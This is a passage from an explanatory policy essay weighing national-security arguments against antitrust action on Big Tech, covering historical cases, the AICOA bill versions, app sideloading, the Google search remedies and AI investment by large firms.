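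Cybersecurity is harder to judge, because when most computers run the same system, both flaws and repairs spread widely. In 2002 Microsoft had about 94 percent of the market for consumer operating software, and viruses that exploited Windows could disable large numbers of American computers at once. Security specialists call this a monoculture, like a field in which one disease can kill every plant. Microsoft's reach also helped during the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when Russian hackers hid malicious code in software that thousands of organisations used. Microsoft sent an update to Windows computers that quarantined the program and slowed its spread.

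ITIF replied that smaller companies are just as vulnerable, noting that Microsoft was the only technology firm among the targets of the 15 largest cyberattacks of 2021. But the coalition was worried about how much damage one successful attack could do, which a count of attacks does not measure.

### Earlier appeals to national security

Companies and their allies in government have used security against antitrust for more than a century. Laskai and Foster collect the main American cases:

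| Period | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Standard Oil, DuPont, General Electric, Alcoa and others | The Justice Department dropped or postponed its cases |
| 1949–1956 | AT&T | President Truman delayed a suit, and a later settlement let AT&T keep its manufacturing arm |
| 1950s | Western oil companies | President Eisenhower halted investigations after the Suez Crisis |
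| Cold War | United Fruit | The company won only a delay, and the suit eventually broke it up |
| Cold War | IBM | Enforcers rejected the company's appeal |
| 1981–1984 | AT&T | President Reagan declined to stop the case, and the break-up went ahead |
| 2001 | Microsoft | A judge told both sides to settle soon after the attacks of 11 September |
| 2019 | Qualcomm | The Justice Department backed the company against another federal agency, and an appeals court ruled for it on other grounds |

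Laskai and Foster conclude that the harms people feared from break-ups "have rarely been realized". The record supports this only in part, because the government gave way in about half of these cases, and nobody can know what a break-up would have done in them. The AT&T case of the 1980s is the best test. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that the Pentagon depended on AT&T's national network to command its forces, even in a nuclear war. The judge took this seriously enough to require a control centre that could run the separated networks in an emergency. The break-up went ahead with this safeguard, much as Bateman later recommended for the technology companies.

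The timing of these national security claims gives some grounds for suspicion. EFF notes that a jury awarded AT&T's rival MCI $1.8 billion in antitrust damages a year before the Pentagon defended AT&T. Google told the Justice Department in 2025, after losing the search case, that penalties would harm national security. Mike Davis, a conservative campaigner against Big Tech, complained in The Washington Times (2025) that Google had not explained how.

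### Who pays for the argument

The critics also say that many people who defend Big Tech on security grounds have a financial interest in doing so. Soon after the twelve former officials wrote to Congress in September 2021, Politico reported that all of them had ties to major technology companies. They had either worked with the companies or served at organisations that received money from them. Greenwald quotes these findings at length in *Former Intelligence Officials, Citing Russia, Say Big Tech Monopoly Power is Vital*.

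Seven of the twelve signatories, including Leon Panetta and Michael Morell, held roles at Beacon Global Strategies, the firm that Kitchen joined more than a year later. A person familiar with the matter told Politico that Google was a Beacon client. Frances Townsend advised American Edge, a group that Facebook funded and that opposed stronger antitrust laws. She also sat on the boards of the Atlantic Council and other research organisations that technology companies helped fund, but these more remote ties are weak evidence of why she signed.

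Evidence of direct payment later emerged for a different letter. In 2022 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, and two other former officials warned congressional leaders that AICOA and the Open App Markets Act would leave the industry vulnerable to China. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, used tax disclosures to show that a trade association representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The letter did not mention the money, though the members of Congress who read it had good reason to want to know about it.

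Kitchen cited the twelve officials approvingly, but he did not sign their letter, and Politico's findings and the payments to O'Brien's firm do not involve Kitchen. Money may not explain the officials' views. Greenwald, who criticizes them harshly, thinks some sincerely favor having a few powerful platforms because such companies tend to support American foreign policy.

The antitrust side has interests too. When Ellis wrote the Heritage paper, he was also general counsel of Rumble, a video company suing Google under antitrust law, as the paper disclosed. Heritage had turned down six-figure donations from Google and Facebook in 2020, according to Axios' *Heritage Foundation turned down six-figure tech donations* (2021). These facts are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't settle whether Arrow was right about monopolists or whether smaller companies could pay for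 a quantum computer.

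## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

In 2021 both sides were mostly making predictions. Some of those predictions are now testable, because a judge has since decided whether to break up Google, and companies outside Kitchen's six have joined the leaders in AI. The dispute over AICOA is easier to check because much of it concerns what the bill required.

### Would AICOA have weakened security?

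The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2021) contains two versions of the bill: the text Senator Klobuchar introduced in October 2021 and the rewritten text the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in March 2022. The first version covered a platform only if it had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 business users, and its owner had more than $550 billion in American sales or market value. The platform also had to be a "critical trading partner", meaning it could cut businesses off from their customers or from tools they needed.

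Such a platform could not favour its own products, hold back rivals or apply its terms of service unequally if this would materially harm competition. Other rules applied without proof of such harm. For example, the company could not deny businesses features that its own competing products used, or use their private data to compete against them. The fine for a violation could reach 15 percent of the company's American revenue for the period of the violation.

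Kitchen's most striking objection concerned Google's Threat Analysis Group, which was tracking more than 270 government-backed hacking groups and had issued over 50,000 warnings in a year. Google also uses the group's findings to protect Gmail, and Kitchen feared that a court might see this as favouring Google's services over other companies' security products. But the government would have had to show that Google had favoured itself unfairly and materially harmed competition. Even then, Google could have defended itself by proving that its conduct was necessary to protect users' safety or the platform's security. Kitchen does not mention this defence, and it is hard to see how Google could have lost a case over warning people that a foreign government was trying to hack them.

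The duty to share features gives Kitchen's worry more support. A rival email security company might have complained that it lacked threat data available to Gmail. The government would not have had to prove harm to competition, so Google would have had to justify the difference. But the bill did not require companies to hand over trade secrets, and that exception might have covered the data.

Kitchen also wrote that the bill would make platforms "interoperable" with one another, and that security would sink to the lowest common denominator. The bill's duty was narrower. For example, if Apple's own payment app could use the iPhone's contactless chip, a rival's payment app would have been entitled to use it too. Such access still carries some risk, because more outside software can reach sensitive parts of the phone. *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes, 2022), a neutral analysis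 for the Congressional Research Service, noted that some kinds of interoperability can endanger privacy and data security. The bill had defences for such cases, but the company had to prove that they applied.

### Which version each side was reading

Kitchen's article uses the size thresholds from the October 2021 text. He mentioned that new text had come out that morning but did not discuss its changes. The October text already had the security defence but no exceptions for foreign adversaries. The new text added several. It gave no rights to companies controlled by the Chinese government or to any company that was "a clear national security risk". It did not require platforms to share data with anyone on a federal sanctions or security list, and it ruled out any reading of the duties that would probably send data to the Chinese government.

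Ellis and Frederick wrote nine months later, when they could read these exceptions, and accused the bill's opponents of ignoring them. That charge was fair by October 2022, but it is harsher against someone who wrote on the day the new text appeared.

The bill's supporters also sometimes relied on outdated text. Schneier (2022), a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, told senators in *Letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on App Stores* that the bill banned only "unfairly preferencing" a platform's own products. He wrote this 11 days after the committee's vote, and the new text had dropped the word "unfairly". The change does not affect his main point that a security measure favours no one if it treats every app alike, including the platform's own.

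*Manager's Amendment Shows AICOA Not Ready for Prime Time*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, the industry blog that had publicised the twelve officials' letter, did examine the new text. It objected that hostile apps and fraudsters rarely appear on government lists, so a platform might have to keep dealing with them. This is a gap in the exception for companies on those lists, but a platform could still have used the general security defence. The new text also extended the bill to platforms with a billion users worldwide, whatever their owner was worth. Sykes thought that this could include TikTok, so Kitchen's claim that the rules would not bind foreign companies was less true of the new text than of the old.

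The bill's sponsors changed it again before they reintroduced it in June 2026:

| | October 2021 | March 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's size | Over $550 billion in US sales or market value | The same, with alternatives for private companies and for platforms with a billion users | At least $175 billion in average annual revenue |
| Platform's reach in the US | 50 million users or 100,000 business users | The same | 34 percent of people over 12, or of households |
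| Proof needed for the security defence | More likely than not | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence, with records from the time |
| Exceptions for foreign adversaries | None | Companies that an adversary's government controls, and transfers of data to that government | The same, with companies organised under an adversary's laws added |
| Largest fine | 15 percent of US revenue | 15 percent | 10 percent |

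Kitchen's objection is stronger against the new bill than it was against the one he read. Sykes reports that many judges take "clear and convincing" to mean a probability of about 75 percent. The U.S. Senate's reintroduced *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* also requires a company to produce records, made at or before the time it acted, that describe the risk it was trying to address. A security team that blocks a suspicious app in a hurry may not have written the risk down. But the exceptions for Chinese companies are wider than before. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group that supports the bill, thinks the revisions generally improve it.

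### Sideloading and the European evidence

Kitchen wrote that AICOA would make it illegal for Apple to block sideloading, the installation of apps from outside its store, on the iPhone. Neither printed Senate version of the bill mentions sideloading. The Open App Markets Act contained an explicit requirement to allow it, and Schneier's reply on sideloading is about that bill. AICOA might have had a similar effect if a court had decided that rival app stores were entitled to the same access as Apple's own, but Kitchen presented that effect as certain.

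His security concern is still serious. Less careful app stores had carried Chinese copies of WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, which sent users' private data to the Chinese Communist Party. A later Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Republicans should reject Democrats' antitrust power grab*, raised a related problem. In 2024 Congress ordered app stores to drop TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Such an order would achieve much less if people could install the app from a foreign website.

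Schneier answered that the iPhone's operating system would still limit what a malicious app could do, and that nobody would have to use another store. Apple's reviewers had also approved "stalkerware", software that secretly tracks a phone's owner. Ellis and Frederick added that Mac users can install programs from anywhere, yet Apple advertises the Mac as secure. They also pointed out that Apple had removed Signal and VPN apps from its Chinese store, which left dissidents with no other way to install them.

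Apple replied to Schneier that outside app stores are a major source of malware on phones that allow them. But according to PhoneArena, it conceded that state-sponsored hackers could break the iPhone's security directly, though it called such attacks a rare threat to consumers. So app review seems to protect mainly against common scams. That is a good reason for consumers to want it, but a weaker national security argument unless a foreign government runs the scam.

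The EU's Digital Markets Act is a partial test of Kitchen's argument. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Apple still checks apps from those stores for malware before people can install them. So a law can require Apple to allow other stores without ending all screening, a possibility Kitchen did not consider. Apple has also withheld some features from Europeans, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and says it has found no safe way to open them to other companies' devices. This could be evidence for Kitchen's fear about interoperability, or Apple could be withholding the features to put pressure on regulators.

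American opponents of AICOA mostly cite Europe as a warning about cost. A coalition letter, *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), objects that the bill copies a European law that falls disproportionately on American companies. Comparing malware on iPhones inside and outside the EU would provide more evidence about security. Even that might not settle the matter soon, because the new app stores in the EU stayed small compared with Apple's own in their first two years.

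### The argument in the Google search case

Google brought the security argument to court after Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The company had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine. That November the Justice Department, then under President Biden, proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies.

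Google argued that national security required it to keep its AI investments, according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*. Others gave economic reasons against a forced sale. Castro, in *How DOJ's Proposal to Break Up Google Would Hurt U.S. Competitiveness*, written for a think tank affiliated with ITIF, warned that start-ups would lose an important source of money. Anthropic, in which Google held a stake, told the court that a forced sale would lower its value and help its larger rivals.

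In March 2025 the department, by then under President Trump, dropped the demand, saying that evidence from the case showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It did not give national security as its reason, though Mintz noted that the decision suited the new administration's hands-off approach to AI. The department still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of new deals instead.

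The U.S. Department of Justice kept its demand for the sale of Chrome. Google responded that it was especially able to protect the browser and its users' data from security threats. The department's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) dismissed this as a "too big to fail" argument. The department wrote that national security was a matter for the executive branch and that the government would vet any buyer for security risks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had testified that other American companies could run a browser and protect user data. Google also depended on 30 to 40 outside security vendors and nearly 19,000 packages of open-source software.

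The department compared Google's plea with AT&T's in the 1980s and noted that Google's position was weaker because the Pentagon had supported AT&T, whereas Google made its plea alone. The department was less careful when it credited AT&T's break-up in its brief with laying the foundation of the internet, since researchers had already built the internet's early networks with Pentagon money. The department also wanted to win its case, so its view of the security risk was not neutral.

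On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, or a later sale of the Android operating system if competition failed to recover. He wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used either product to impose its illegal restraints. Hughes Hubbard, a law firm, reports that he called the sale of Chrome "a poor fit" for the case because the link between Chrome and the harm was too weak and the government had not shown that a sale was necessary. The Reason Foundation quotes him as saying that a sale would also be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He did not mention national security in the summary of his conclusions at the start of the opinion.

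In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), AI made Mehta more cautious about the future of the market but also gave him a reason to impose wider conduct rules. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", and tens of millions of people were using chatbots for questions they once typed into a search engine. But he also found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google, and he wanted to stop its dominance in search from spreading to AI, so he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app. His reasoning was more complicated than the account from the news service MLex, which gave competition from AI as the one key reason that Google kept Chrome.

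Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, but it may keep paying to be the default search engine. Mehta declined to ban self-preferencing, finding no legal or factual basis for a ban in this case. A ban like AICOA's would probably need a new law.

The result was close to what Kitchen wanted: Google was held liable under existing law but was not broken up. The court relied on ordinary antitrust reasoning about causes and remedies, however, so the case does not show that courts accept the security argument. Both the monopoly ruling and the remedies were appealed. In November 2025 another federal judge also declined to break up Meta, rejecting the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed.

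Google's claims were too general to test Kitchen's argument well. A better test would be a case in which the Pentagon or an intelligence agency assessed a particular remedy and told the judge what it would damage, as the defence secretary did for AT&T.

### Does leading AI depend on the giants?

As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of these three, only Google was among the six companies whose research budgets Kitchen added up. OpenAI and Anthropic were small when he began writing, and he did not predict that they would overtake Apple, Meta and Amazon in the technology he thought most important for security.

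Ellis and Frederick predicted that newcomers would supply the innovation America needed, and on frontier AI they look largely right. But big tech companies supplied the newcomers with money and computing power. Google invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023, by Castro's account, and by the end of 2024 Amazon had committed a total of $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised that same month, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

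Kitchen's supporters can argue that very large companies paid for the newer ones out of their profits and built the data centres the newer ones run on. Anthropic's plea to the court supports them, although Anthropic had an interest in keeping its investor. The argument works best against a remedy that would stop large companies from investing in AI, like the one the Justice Department dropped. It is much weaker against AICOA, which would not have prevented Google from buying a stake in Anthropic or Amazon from renting it computers.

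The antitrust side can point out that a start-up can get the money and computing power it needs from companies that don't have a monopoly in something else. OpenAI raised much of its money from the Japanese investor SoftBank and has bought computing from Oracle. Many of its chips come from Nvidia, which is enormous but was not on Kitchen's list. Google's and Amazon's investments may also give them influence over companies that could replace them, as the Justice Department feared. But Anthropic has kept some freedom to choose, because its agreement with Google was not exclusive and it buys computing from several suppliers.

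The 2026 version of AICOA would treat these companies differently. It counts a digital assistant as a platform, so it could cover Google's, but OpenAI and Anthropic fall well below its threshold of $175 billion in annual revenue. Kitchen would probably call this a penalty for success. The bill's supporters see it as a way to keep an older, larger company from using its search engine or phones to push aside the two companies that have challenged it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*, the bill does not let the government dictate how anyone develops AI.

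The evidence from defence contracting is similarly mixed. Ellis and Frederick named Anduril, which makes autonomous vehicles and military software, and Shield AI, whose software can fly aircraft without GPS, communications or a human pilot. Anduril, founded in 2017, won a contract worth almost $1 billion in 2022. Its valuation rose from around $7 billion that year to $30.5 billion by June 2025. Earlier in 2025 it took over the Army's combat headset programme from Microsoft, one of Kitchen's six companies, which had struggled to make a headset that soldiers liked.

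But Microsoft stayed on as the cloud provider for the headsets, and Anduril soon brought in Meta to help design new ones. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had sold his first company to Facebook for about $2 billion, which helped him start Anduril. Neither Anduril nor Shield AI has had to build a worldwide cloud network or train a leading general-purpose model. Their success shows that smaller companies can turn AI into weapons and military equipment, but it is weaker evidence that they could pay for the most expensive research that this work depends on.

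Testing how much the giants' size matters would require seeing what happens when a leading AI company loses their backing. Kitchen's argument would be much weaker if Anthropic or OpenAI could replace that money and computing at a similar price. If they fell behind, he would have better evidence than he got from adding up research budgets. The dropped proposal in the Google case would have come close to such a test, but the department decided the risk was too great.
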